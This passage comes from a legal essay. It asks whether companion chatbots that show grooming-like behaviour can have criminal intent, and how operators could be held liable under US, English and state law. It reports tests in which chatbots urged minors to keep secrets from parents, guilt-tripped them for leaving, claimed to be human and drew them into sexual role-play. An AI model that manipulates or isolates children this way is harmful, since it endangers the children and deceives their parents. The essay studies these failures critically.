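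The last stage fits only partly, because by definition it comes after the abuse. Even if sexual role-play with a child counts as the abuse, the art teacher character asked for secrecy before it mentioned romance. That is closer to the order researchers have described for online grooming.

The chatbots' attempts to make children feel guilty for leaving, and their claims to be human, don't fit neatly into any category of grooming. Human groomers may threaten to abandon a child, whereas the chatbots more often complained that the child was abandoning them. A groomer may lie about his age or name, as Craig Legare did, but a chatbot's claim to be human has no equivalent in human grooming. The claim still matters because a child who believes it may think she has a friend who will suffer if she tells her mother.

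An orderly progression through the stages of grooming would not show that a chatbot had a plan. Experts in *StagePilot* (2026) reviewed dialogues in which software deliberately simulated a groomer and a victim, and observed that these often moved through the stages faster and in a straighter line than real grooming does. The sexual role-play in the Character.AI test also developed within conversations of an hour or less, while Maxime Bertrand Marchand was in contact with his victim for two years.

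### How the pattern can arise without a plan

None of these tests changed one possible cause of a grooming-like pattern while keeping the others fixed, so the evidence for each cause is indirect and some of it is weak.

Imitation is probably part of the explanation. A language model continues a text in a plausible way, and in many stories a forbidden romance involves secrets. If a conversation opens with an admiring pupil and an attentive teacher, a private lesson and a confession are plausible next scenes. The ParentsTogether Action test provides some evidence of imitation. After the filter blocked a character's sexual message, the character pressed the 12-year-old to move to a private chat, although they were already in one. A man who feared being caught would have a reason to ask for this, but the chatbot gained no privacy from it and may have been repeating what such men write.

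ParentsTogether Action asked whether the training data included predatory conversations. It may have, but training on ordinary romance fiction and online role-play could produce much of the same behaviour. Only someone with access to the training data could find out whether it included such conversations.

The personas that users write are a better-documented cause. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Character.AI users supply a character's name, description and sample dialogue. When the ParentsTogether Action researchers published their own character, it went live immediately, apparently without any safety review. Character.AI told *The Washington Post* that users had created two of the celebrity characters in the test and that the company had removed them.

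*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, found that users clearly wanted intimate role-play and that some complained on Reddit about too little sexual content. It also describes the sexual content as written jointly by the user and the model, so moderators cannot review all of it in advance by checking the persona.

Personas do not explain everything the chatbots said, however. In the ParentsTogether Action test, a 14-year-old boy proposed that a character called "Your Homework Helper" pose as a school friend so that his parents would not worry about its messages. The chatbot agreed, though nothing in a homework tutor's role calls for deceiving parents.

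This tendency to agree may come from training on users' preferences. De Freitas and colleagues cite research that links such training to flattery and to echoing users' beliefs. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested therapist characters and found that they regularly flattered the user. Training could explain that, but so could a persona written to be supportive.

Evidence that companies train chatbots to hold on to users is thinner. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit commercially from longer conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative replies on Flourish, and they take this as evidence that an app's aims affect its behaviour. But the difference could come from the personas, since Flourish offers a single wellness companion, whereas the researchers tested randomly selected popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie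 and Character.AI. Nor does the business model reliably predict the rate of manipulative replies among the other five apps, since Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate.

Messages sent after a child has left are stronger evidence of a commercial aim. Many of the characters in the ParentsTogether Action test sent notifications urging the researchers to come back, and the art teacher's arrived by email. A language model produces text only when a product runs it, so somebody must have built a feature to message absent users. This does not show that anyone chose the words, or that the company trained the model to make users feel guilty.

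Memory can make a relationship seem deeper, and the Kentucky Attorney General notes that Character.AI gave paying subscribers characters with more memory. But manipulation does not depend on a long history, since the manipulative replies to goodbyes came after only four exchanges, in new accounts or fresh conversations. The Consumer Federation of America did find that safeguards weakened as conversations went on, and that two therapist characters eventually supported a user who wanted to come off antidepressants.

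Finally, the child's own messages affect how a chatbot replies. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika with nine invented users who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or who identified as incels. Across 1,674 pairs of messages, Replika mostly expressed curiosity and care, but it frequently mirrored or normalised unsafe ideas. The study does not describe these users as minors, but a chatbot that mirrors an adult's unsafe ideas might well do the same with a child's.

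In *Bartkowski*, Justice Morrison looked for the points where the accused went further than the other person, and that method is useful here too. In one of the ParentsTogether Action conversations, the 14-year-old boy joked about running away with his adult stepsister character, and the chatbot turned the joke into a plan with a timeline and a place to hide money from their parents. The Eeyore character was the first to suggest that the 13-year-old's friends were mocking her. Mirroring alone cannot explain either reply, but a model continuing an adventure or a sad story might produce both without having any goal beyond the next line.

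## Whether a chatbot can have an intention

When a chatbot tells a 13-year-old to hide their talks from her mother, it is natural to ask whether it meant to come between them. That runs together three questions:

- Does the chatbot have experiences, so that it feels something when the girl logs off?
- Is its behaviour directed at a goal, so that it gives a reply because of what the reply will bring about?
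- Should the law treat it as having a purpose?

Whether something has experiences does not determine whether a court can convict it. A toddler who hits his sister to get a toy has experiences and a goal, but no criminal court would try him. A company feels nothing, yet courts convict companies of crimes that require intention.

Grooming offences depend on the accused's goal and on how the law treats that goal. Courts infer the goal from conduct, without asking what the accused felt, and even human groomers may not be fully aware of their motives. Software that worked towards a child's abuse would be just as dangerous to the child if it felt nothing. The offence would not fit software without that aim, even if the software had a rich inner life.

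### Ashton's definitions

Functional intention is intention defined by how a system's behaviour depends on its goals, with no claim about consciousness. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, built his version from English and American criminal law. He assumes that intention does not require a human brain, and points to crows that bend wire into hooks to reach food. On his definition, a system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions when it acts:

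1. **Free agency.** It could have done something else.
2. **Knowledge.** It can observe or infer the result.
3. **Foreseeable causality.** By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. **Aim.** It aims at the result or desires it, or it had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

An intended result need not be likely or happen. An assassin who tries a nearly impossible shot still intends to kill. Whether a system intends a result depends on its own estimates, even if they are wrong, just as a man who writes to a police officer posing as a child is judged on his belief that he is writing to a child.

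The second half of the aim condition is too broad, and only the first half is suitable for grooming. Ashton discusses a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance money and knows that the passengers will die if it explodes. Under this condition he aims at their deaths, because he could have left the bomb at home, which would have been less likely to kill anyone. Elsewhere Ashton treats the deaths as an example of oblique intent, which covers side effects that someone knows are almost certain if he gets what he is after. Luring law needs the distinction between aims and foreseen side effects, and the condition erases it. A chatbot would count as aiming at abuse whenever it foresaw that a reply might make abuse slightly more likely and had a safer reply available.

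Ashton also defines means-end intent, under which a system that intends a final result also intends every necessary step it causes along the way. In 1960 an English court took this view when it held that a man who had bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt the mayor.

Ashton's definition of ulterior intent comes closest to grooming, because it concerns what someone will do later. A system has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the result and has already committed to acting if that situation arises. A man who befriends a girl and will abuse her if they are ever alone fits this definition well. Ashton thinks commitment might be easier to prove in software that stops learning once it is released, since its responses to future situations are already settled. He also notes the awkward consequence that such a program might be guilty,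 on the day of its release, of attempting any crime it would commit under some circumstances.

Not every program can intend things in this sense. Among other things, Ashton requires a system to have a model of what causes what, which it can use to predict the results of its actions. Some algorithms learn which actions have been rewarded without explicitly predicting anything, and a companion chatbot might learn to ask for secrecy in a similar way.

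### The counterfactual test

A court or a psychologist can question a person about his intentions. For software, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test based on what the system would do if circumstances were different. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to get the money, and the destruction of the car is a side effect.

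The formal version represents the situation as a network of causes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and utility (U) is a number for how well the agent does by its own standard. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed another policy, π̂. It intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. In words, the alternative would have been at least as good if it had come with Y thrown in. No smaller set of outcomes may pass the test, which keeps side effects like the car out of Y. The fixing also applies only in the circumstances where the agent's choice matters. An algorithm that shows addictive videos to increase viewing time intends the user to watch. It does not intend the extra viewing time it gets when he falls asleep with the app running, because it could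 not have influenced that.

Another way to test for intent is to ask whether an agent would act differently if an outcome were put out of reach. Ashton describes earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which the intended outcomes are roughly those whose loss would change the agent's best policy. Similarly, if a coach drops a girl as soon as her parents insist on watching every lesson, that is evidence about why he was teaching her. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), extends these accounts to cover side effects that are almost certain to occur.

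Nobody can directly observe a chatbot's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. To test whether a system intends an outcome, an observer guarantees that outcome regardless of what the system does and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. The two definitions are sure to agree only if the system responds optimally to every change and never changes its behaviour without gaining by it, conditions that no real chatbot meets.

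The researchers tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Given the goal of making a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when he mentioned an apple. In another version, the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered him towards monkeys first, so getting him to say "monkey" was an intended means of getting him to say "banana".

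The test also went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the extra sentence may have made it recognise what it was translating, or put caution ahead of helpfulness. Adding words to a conversation to make an outcome certain may also change other things that affect the model's response.

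### A worked example

In an invented example, a company trains two copies of a companion chatbot identically, except that one copy's training also rewards longer use. Researchers run 1,000 test conversations with each copy, using a simulated 13-year-old. In 120 conversations (12%), the copy trained to prolong use advises her to keep their talks secret. The other copy does so in 20 (2%).

The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the copies differ only in that one part of their training, that part must have caused the increase. It accounts for about 100 of the 120 conversations with secrecy advice, though nobody can tell which 100. The other 20 or so presumably stem from something else, such as the romance fiction in the model's training data.

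This shows an effect of training, but not yet a goal. Perhaps secrecy advice tended to come before long sessions during training, and the chatbot picked up the habit of giving it. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, an article on crimes by autonomous software, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) distinguish "reflex" agents from goal-based ones. A reflex agent goes straight from perception to action. A goal-based agent may do exactly the same thing, but it does so because it predicts that the action will serve its goal.

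Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by changing what secrecy would achieve and keeping everything else the same. In each new set of conversations, the simulated girl adds one sentence about her use of the app. The table shows the rates of secrecy advice expected under each explanation.

| What the girl adds | If secrecy is a habit | If the goal is longer use |
|---|---|---|
| She will be on the app for an hour a day, for now | About 12% | About 12% |
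| She will be on the app for an hour a day, whatever happens | About 12% | About 2% |
| The app is closing for good tonight | About 12% | About 2% |
| Her mother will pay for another year if the girl tells her about the talks | About 12% | 2% or less, with advice to tell her mother |

The first row, included because of the C-4 problem, mentions the daily hour without guaranteeing it. If the rate also fell there, the wording would be the cause. Longer use is guaranteed in the second row and impossible in the third.

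The last row would be the most informative, because the chatbot would have to do the opposite of what usually worked in training. It also matches a test that Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends an outcome watches for signs of success or failure and adjusts accordingly. For example, a driver trying to hit a pedestrian will change course if the pedestrian does.

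If the rates stayed at 12%, that would count against a goal but not rule one out. The chatbot might not take the girl's sentence seriously. It might also have two reasons for advising secrecy, such as prolonging use and staying in character as a jealous boyfriend, and either could be enough for it to continue. Similarly, someone who gives to charity both to help people and to impress his friends may keep giving after his friends are impressed.

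### Longer use and sexual purpose

If the chatbot passes all these tests, it intends to prolong the girl's use of the app. It also intends secrecy or isolation if either is a necessary means to that, which would already be disturbing in a product for children.

The chatbot still has no sexual purpose. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. The girl's new habit of secrecy may make her easier for an adult to abuse later, but that abuse would not advance the chatbot's goal. The chatbot would advise secrecy just as often if researchers could make the abuse certain or impossible. In this respect, the abuse is like Alice's car. Nor is it obliquely intended, because it is far from certain to follow.

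Sexual role-play makes the question harder. A chatbot might draw a girl into it to keep her talking, in which case it would intend the role-play as a means to that end. A man who grooms a girl to sell pictures of her commits luring even if he cares only about the money, so an innocent final goal is no defence. But luring must be aimed at making a listed offence easier to commit, and the chatbot is not a person who could commit one, so prosecutors would have to show that its messages were aimed at an offence by somebody else.

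A persona could also give a chatbot a sexual aim directly. One line of instructions was enough to give GPT-4 the goal of eliciting the word "banana", and a character description with an instruction to seduce the user might work just as well. If the person who wrote the description meant it for children, the law can treat the chatbot as his tool, much as it would treat a letter. If he wrote it for adults and a 13-year-old found it, the chatbot may have a functional intention, shared by no human, to draw her into sexual talk.

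### Whether the law should count such a goal

The easiest objection to functional intention is that a thermostat would have it. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if something else keeps the room at 20 degrees, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room when it turns the boiler on. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers a broad range of systems. They think it fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent, which makes intention a matter of degree, but criminal courts need a yes or a no. They also cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against describing language models with words like "believes" and "intends" because they lead people to assume a human-like mind.

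Thermostats pass a crude version of the definition, but this does not refute it. The criteria in the table above are much stricter, and a thermostat fails them because it cannot find a new way to warm the room when its boiler breaks.

Recent AI agents can show something like intention. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports evidence from two experiments with autonomous agents, one in which they held to an objective through a cascade of failures and one in which they devised negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. These results weaken the claim that software can only have habits, although an agent working on a task is different from a companion chatbot talking with a child.

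Gervais and Nay argue that the law should stop asking whether AI systems "really" have intentions. In their view, legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts infer it from circumstances and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay would treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

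Their criminal law examples help their case more than the farm example does. Contract law judges words by their outward meaning to protect the buyer who relied on them. Grooming law does nearly the reverse, because the message is outwardly friendly and the crime lies in the purpose behind it. A court that judged a groomer's messages by what they reasonably conveyed would often acquit him.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, and that a law that requires intention may let the people who use such programs escape liability. They suggest that the law could either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care from those who design and run it.

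Their best argument is that the reasons for requiring proof of a mental state don't apply to chatbots. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for threats had some awareness of how others would take his words. Without that requirement, people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. A chatbot has no liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear. The purpose test protects the swimming teacher who is kind to a shy pupil, but it is hard to see why software should have the same protection.

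Neither remedy makes a chatbot a groomer, however. If a chatbot advises a child to keep a secret, the foreseeable consequence is that the child keeps it, and presuming that the chatbot intended this does not establish a sexual purpose. Reasonable care is a sensible standard for the defamation and copyright claims that Ayres and Balkin discuss, but applying it to a serious offence like Victoria's, which depends on purpose, would change the offence drastically.

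### Whether to punish the system itself

In 2015 Swiss police seized the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities eventually returned the project but not the Ecstasy. The program chose its purchases at random, so it would fail the counterfactual test for intending to buy drugs.

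Abbott and Sarch use the case to introduce what they call hard AI crimes, in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable human being is criminally at fault. They take seriously the idea of convicting the machine. The obvious objection is that it has no mental states and cannot weigh reasons, so it can neither satisfy the definition of the crime nor deserve blame. Abbott and Sarch consider three replies:

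- **Borrow a human's state of mind,** as the law does for companies. This does not help if no human being had the required purpose.
- **Create offences for AI with no mental element.** In the case of grooming, that would remove the one thing that separates the crime from friendliness.
- **Define mental elements for AI directly,** using tests like Bratman's. A system would be culpable if it could take account of people's legally protected interests and its behaviour showed too little regard for them.

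They conclude that punishing AI is coherent in theory but not justified in practice, because it would require radical legal changes, might confuse people about what criminal punishment means, and could lead to demands for AI rights. Modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same. The practical case for punishing a companion chatbot is weaker still, because if a character were deleted as punishment, its operator could start another copy the same day.

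Nerantzi and Sartor agree that blame is out of place but think deterrence is not. They are interested in acts that look innocent and become criminal only because of their purpose, which is also how grooming offences work. Their main example is a trading program that learns to "spoof" a market by placing orders it intends to cancel. Suppose manipulation earns the program 10 units if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, the chance of detection is 20%, and honest trading earns 2. Manipulation is then worth 9.6 on average, so the program manipulates. A penalty of 100 for detected manipulation brings the average down to −10.4, and the program trades honestly. (Any penalty above 38 would be enough.)

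In theory, a penalty could deter a program that weighs money against risk. A companion chatbot's language model does not factor in fines when it generates a reply, so in practice a penalty would deter the company, and the model's behaviour would change only if the company retrained or reprogrammed it.

The trading example also differs from grooming in how the program's goal relates to the forbidden intention. Spoofing is a crime because of the intention to cancel the orders, and cancelling them is a step towards profit, so a program whose only goal is profit ends up with that intention. A chatbot whose only goal is longer use can achieve it without anyone abusing the child, so its goal does not lead it to the purpose that grooming law forbids.

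In a later chapter, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025, *Crimes without criminals*) say the gap in liability covers harmful acts that no human planned or could foresee. Companion chatbots fit that description less well now that ParentsTogether Action and others have published what the products write to children. A Max Planck Institute project on AI crime compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally without being culpable. It proposes building legal compliance into the agents and would punish only the humans who fail to do so or who delegate to the agents carelessly.

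## Whether the company can be at fault instead

The operator of a companion chatbot is a more sensible defendant than the chatbot, but an operator is usually a company, and a company has no mind either. Criminal law deals with this through rules of attribution, which treat the acts or state of mind of people in a company as the company's own. Judges developed those rules for companies whose employees lied or paid bribes themselves. When a chatbot advises a 13-year-old to hide their conversations from her mother, no employee has written the message, and probably none has read it.

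Suppose the invented company that trained two copies of a chatbot releases the one that advised secrecy in 12% of test conversations, instead of the one that did so in 2%. Nobody at the company wants a child to be abused, but a product manager has read a safety tester's report of these figures and kept the training that caused the difference, because it makes people use the app for longer.

### Employees, managers and pooled knowledge

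In American federal courts, a company is generally guilty if any employee commits a crime while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, in the case of a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The rule applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction over an illegal boycott. A purchasing agent had threatened a supplier with the loss of a hotel's business, although his manager had told him not to.

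This rule covers almost every employee, but it applies only if one of them committed a crime. For luring, that person would have to communicate with the girl in order to make a sexual offence easier. The tester was looking for flaws and the manager was trying to keep users, so neither had that purpose. The company could be at fault if an engineer built a character to seduce children and did so partly for the company's benefit.

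For serious crimes, many states use a narrower rule that looks only at directors and senior managers. These people decide how the chatbot works, but they are even less likely than a tester to have seen what it wrote to a particular child.

Some courts have also pooled what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made by presenting several smaller cheques at once. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so if three employees each understood one part of the reporting rule, the bank understood all of it. Another appeals court rejected this approach in a 2010 fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*, partly because it could make a company liable when nobody there knew anything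 was wrong.

Pooling employees' knowledge would help prosecutors show that a chatbot company knew it was making some children easier to abuse. The tester knows about the secrecy advice, an analyst knows that many users are 13, and a staff psychologist knows that secrecy helps abusers. But pooling their knowledge would not establish a sexual purpose, because none of them has one.

### Pennsylvania's rule on organisations

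Section 307 of title 18 of Pennsylvania's statutes sets out when a corporation can be guilty. For most crimes in that title, including misdemeanour corruption of minors, the board or a "high managerial agent" must have "authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated" the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or anyone else with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. A corporation can also be guilty if it fails to carry out a specific duty that the law imposes on corporations.

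The rule can work well when people do the harm. In *Commonwealth v. Penn Valley Resorts* (1985), the Superior Court upheld a resort company's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. The person in charge had let drinking go on at the resort, and an underage student got drunk there and died driving away.

Even if the product manager is senior enough to count, he cannot have "recklessly tolerated" an offence by the chatbot, because a chatbot cannot commit one. Prosecutors would do better to argue that the manager performed the offence himself by keeping the feature. Recklessness is probably enough under the corruption statute, but prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a decision about how to train software can corrupt a child the manager has never met.

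Section 307 also gives companies a bad incentive. The tester is not a high managerial agent, so the company is safer from liability if her report never reaches one. Oddly, the company is more exposed for encouraging a minor to skip school. That is normally a summary offence, the least serious kind, and the act of any employee doing his job is enough to make a company liable for a summary offence.

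### Senior managers in English law

For a long time, English courts were even more reluctant to convict large companies. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior for his failings to count as Tesco's own. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that this "directing mind and will" approach prevailed throughout the 20th century. A 2023 statute let prosecutors charge companies with crimes committed by their senior managers, but only for listed economic offences such as fraud.

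Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended that rule to every offence on 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits any crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that "senior manager" covers anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the test is a person's real influence, not their job title. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the section also applies to some foreign companies, which matters because many popular chatbots are American.

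The product manager may well be a senior manager under this definition. But section 250 attributes a person's crime to the company, and he has not committed one, because the English offence of sexual communication with a child requires a purpose of sexual gratification and he wanted longer sessions. The reform greatly increases the number of people whose crimes a company is liable for, but it doesn't make a crime that requires a particular purpose any easier to prove.

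### New Hampshire's chatbot offence

New Hampshire has a criminal offence specifically for chatbot operators. Paragraph III-a of RSA 639:3, the state's law on endangering children, took effect on 1 January 2026, and breaching it is a misdemeanour. According to the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 143* (2025), the state's House of Representatives approved an early version by 368 votes to 4 but the final version by only 200 to 166.

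The paragraph in the New Hampshire General Court's *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent* applies to an "owner or operator" of an online service, including the provider of a chatbot or "character AI". It also refers to services "the sole purpose of which" is open-ended AI communication. This limit may apply to the whole list or only to the last item, "other computer application". If it applies to the whole list, the law still covers a simple companion app, but Snap could argue that Snapchat exists mainly so that people can message each other. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product also writes code and makes images.

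The operator must know what intent lies behind a message "at the time that they direct the communication to the child". A chatbot's reply takes seconds and normally goes out without anyone reading it. A product manager may have seen the test figures, but he does not know what the chatbot is telling a particular child at that moment.

A prosecutor might reply that a company with enough users does know. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations with children, and has 50,000 such conversations a day. That averages five cases a day, and the chance of a day with none is less than 1%. The company can be practically certain that some child will receive such a message today, which is normally enough for knowledge of a result. But the statute refers to "the communication", which most naturally means that the operator must know about a particular message. A good reason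 not to stretch that wording is that a company could then be guilty because it is large, even if its product is much safer than a small rival's.

The communication must also be "made with the intent" to bring about one of the listed acts, but the paragraph does not specify whose intent. It could be the intent of someone at the company, the user who wrote the persona, or conceivably the chatbot itself, if a court accepted functional intention. In any case, the operator must know of the intent, so prosecutors may have to prove one party's intent and another's knowledge of it.

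Finally, the aim must be that the child "imminently engage in" an act on the list, which covers sexually explicit conduct, making images of it, illegal use of drugs or alcohol, self-harm or suicide, and violent crime. This requirement resembles the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court held that states may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at, and likely to produce, imminent lawless action. It may therefore help the law survive a free speech challenge. But it also excludes nearly all grooming, which is slow, because a man who spends three months on compliments and secrets is not trying to get the child to do anything on the list right away.

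The table applies the last requirement to behaviour that testers have recorded or states have alleged.

| Chatbot behaviour | Is it aimed at a listed act? | Is the act imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging secrets from parents | No | Not applicable |
| Telling a girl that her friends mocked her | No | Not applicable |
| Planning to run away with a boy | No | Not applicable |
| Sexual role-play | Perhaps, if typed role-play is "conduct" | Yes |
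| Explaining how to hide the smell of alcohol | Doubtful, since it conceals drinking | Doubtful |
| Giving a supposed 12-year-old tips for a sexual encounter with a man of 31 | Probably | Depends on when they will meet |
| Encouraging self-harm | Yes | Often |

Even in the bottom row, prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew of the message and the intent behind it when it was sent. They might manage this if an employee was watching the conversation live and let it continue, or if the company had scripted the message itself. Otherwise, they will rarely be able to prove it.

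Paragraph III-a also has two exemptions. One protects cloud, telecommunications and information services when they provide content that another person created or supplied. An operator might try to rely on this because Character.AI's users write the personas, but the model writes the replies. The other covers chatbots that are "integral or incidental" to a video game, film or "similar interactive experience". A company that sells role-play could argue that it offers such an experience.

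The first paragraph of the same law is much older and has no "sole purpose" limit or imminence requirement. It covers anyone who knowingly endangers a child's welfare by inducing the child to do something dangerous. This old offence might be easier to use than the new one against a company that knew its chatbot was doing this, although keeping a secret from one's mother is not usually dangerous in itself.

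### Who may sue under the civil provision

The same bill created a civil counterpart, RSA 507:8-k, with the same knowledge requirement, the same five kinds of act and the same exemptions. The New Hampshire General Court's *Enforcement Action for Solicitation of Children Through Responsive Generative Communication* makes an operator liable to the child, a parent or a "next friend" (someone who brings a case on a child's behalf). Damages are at least $1,000 per violation. The bill's title describes this as a "private right of action", which suggests families can sue, but the section also gives the attorney general "the sole right of action".

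The best reading of these passages together is probably that the attorney general sues and the child receives the money. A court would be reluctant to ignore the word "sole", which is far clearer than a title. But under that reading, the "next friend" has little to do, and no private person can use the private right of action.

Before suing, the attorney general must give the operator written notice and 90 days to fix the violations. If the operator offers satisfactory assurances, the attorney general cannot sue over those violations. A family whose child had already been hurt would then receive nothing under this section.

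### Recklessness and the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress in October 2025, would set a lower fault level. It would create two federal crimes, each punishable by a fine of up to $250,000. The first is making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The second applies the same fault level to chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out serious violence.

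*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 30 April 2026. The committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on 11 May. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill also competes with four other child-safety proposals that a Senate committee has advanced and a separate package that the House has passed, all described in Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

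The amended text, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), is a clear improvement on the original. The original would have punished anyone who designed, developed or offered a chatbot in reckless disregard of the fact that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticized that standard as vague, which is fair because every chatbot poses some risk. Prosecutors would now have to show what the chatbot does, and that the company knew of it or recklessly disregarded it.

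This avoids much of the difficulty with New Hampshire's offence, because the fault concerns the decision to offer the product and doesn't require anyone to have read a particular message. If the tester's report had been about sexual role-play with children, the manager who read it and kept the chatbot available would be in serious legal trouble, and so would the company under the federal rule on attribution.

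The bill has a weakness when applied to large operators. It neither defines "reckless disregard" nor provides a defence for a company that has found a rare fault and is working to fix it. A court could interpret the term as the *Model Penal Code* does, limiting it to substantial and unjustifiable risks. But the bill also punishes companies that act knowingly, and a company that tests carefully will know about its rare faults.

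Neither crime covers secrecy, flattery or isolation. The bill deals with these indirectly, through a civil rule that would bar minors from using AI companions. The bill's definition of a companion includes chatbots whose "persistent responses" suggest affection or attachment to the user.

### What a company ought to know

England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 sets the fault level lower still. Someone commits the basic offence by pursuing a course of conduct that he knows "or ought to know" amounts to harassment. He can therefore be guilty without noticing anything wrong, if a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct was harassment.

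The Court of Appeal has applied this act to automated messages. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer kept receiving bills and letters threatening legal action. When she sued, British Gas asked the court to throw out the claim, arguing among other things that a computer had generated the letters. Lord Justice Jacob replied that real people program computers and enter the material. The court let the claim go ahead, and Lord Justice Sedley rejected the idea that a large company could not be responsible for the mistakes of its computerised system.

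The comparison is imperfect because a language model is less predictable than a billing system. Harassment is also the wrong label for most of what companion chatbots do, since harassment involves oppressive conduct and a lonely child may welcome every compliment. A legislature could still use the same fault level in a new offence. The product manager could then be found at fault even if he had never realised that secrecy helps abusers, because a reasonable person who had read the tester's report would have realised it.

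The phrase "the same information" partly rewards ignorance, because a company that never runs tests has less information. But parents' complaints and published tests, such as ParentsTogether Action's, would still count if they had reached the company.

### Failure-to-prevent offences

British law also makes companies liable for failing to prevent certain crimes by other people. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a business is guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe for its benefit. Prosecutors need not prove that any manager knew. The business has a defence if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament later created similar offences covering help with tax evasion and, for large organisations, fraud. The law firm Willkie observes that section 250 has no such defence for companies with preventive procedures.

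Offences of failing to prevent a crime, such as bribery, still require a human to have committed that crime, so a chatbot's conduct would not be enough. A user who writes a predatory persona would not count either, because users do not normally perform services for the operator. A legislature would have to replace the underlying crime with a description of what the chatbot must not do, such as encouraging a minor to hide the relationship from her parents. The operator would be guilty if its chatbot did this, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

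This approach best fits harm that a company causes through neglect. The company no longer gains by keeping bad news from senior staff, because it will struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable if it has not tested its chatbot. A careful company could point to its tests even if the chatbot sometimes failed them.

The objection to such an offence is that it punishes conduct far from any abuse with very little proof of fault, which is the reverse of what Andrew Ashworth recommends. His argument is strongest when a person could go to prison for being kind to a child. Wrongly fining a company is a much smaller injustice. But convicting a company that had only been careless of anything resembling grooming would still be misleading, so the offence would need a different name.

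### The evidence each standard would require

The same document can matter a great deal under one standard and very little under another.

| Standard | What prosecutors must prove about the company | Internal evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (luring) | Someone whose mind counts as the company's wanted to make a sexual offence easier | An instruction to build characters that seduce children |
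| Knowledge (New Hampshire) | The operator knew the intent behind a message as it went out | An alert about a live conversation that an employee read and ignored; a script for the message |
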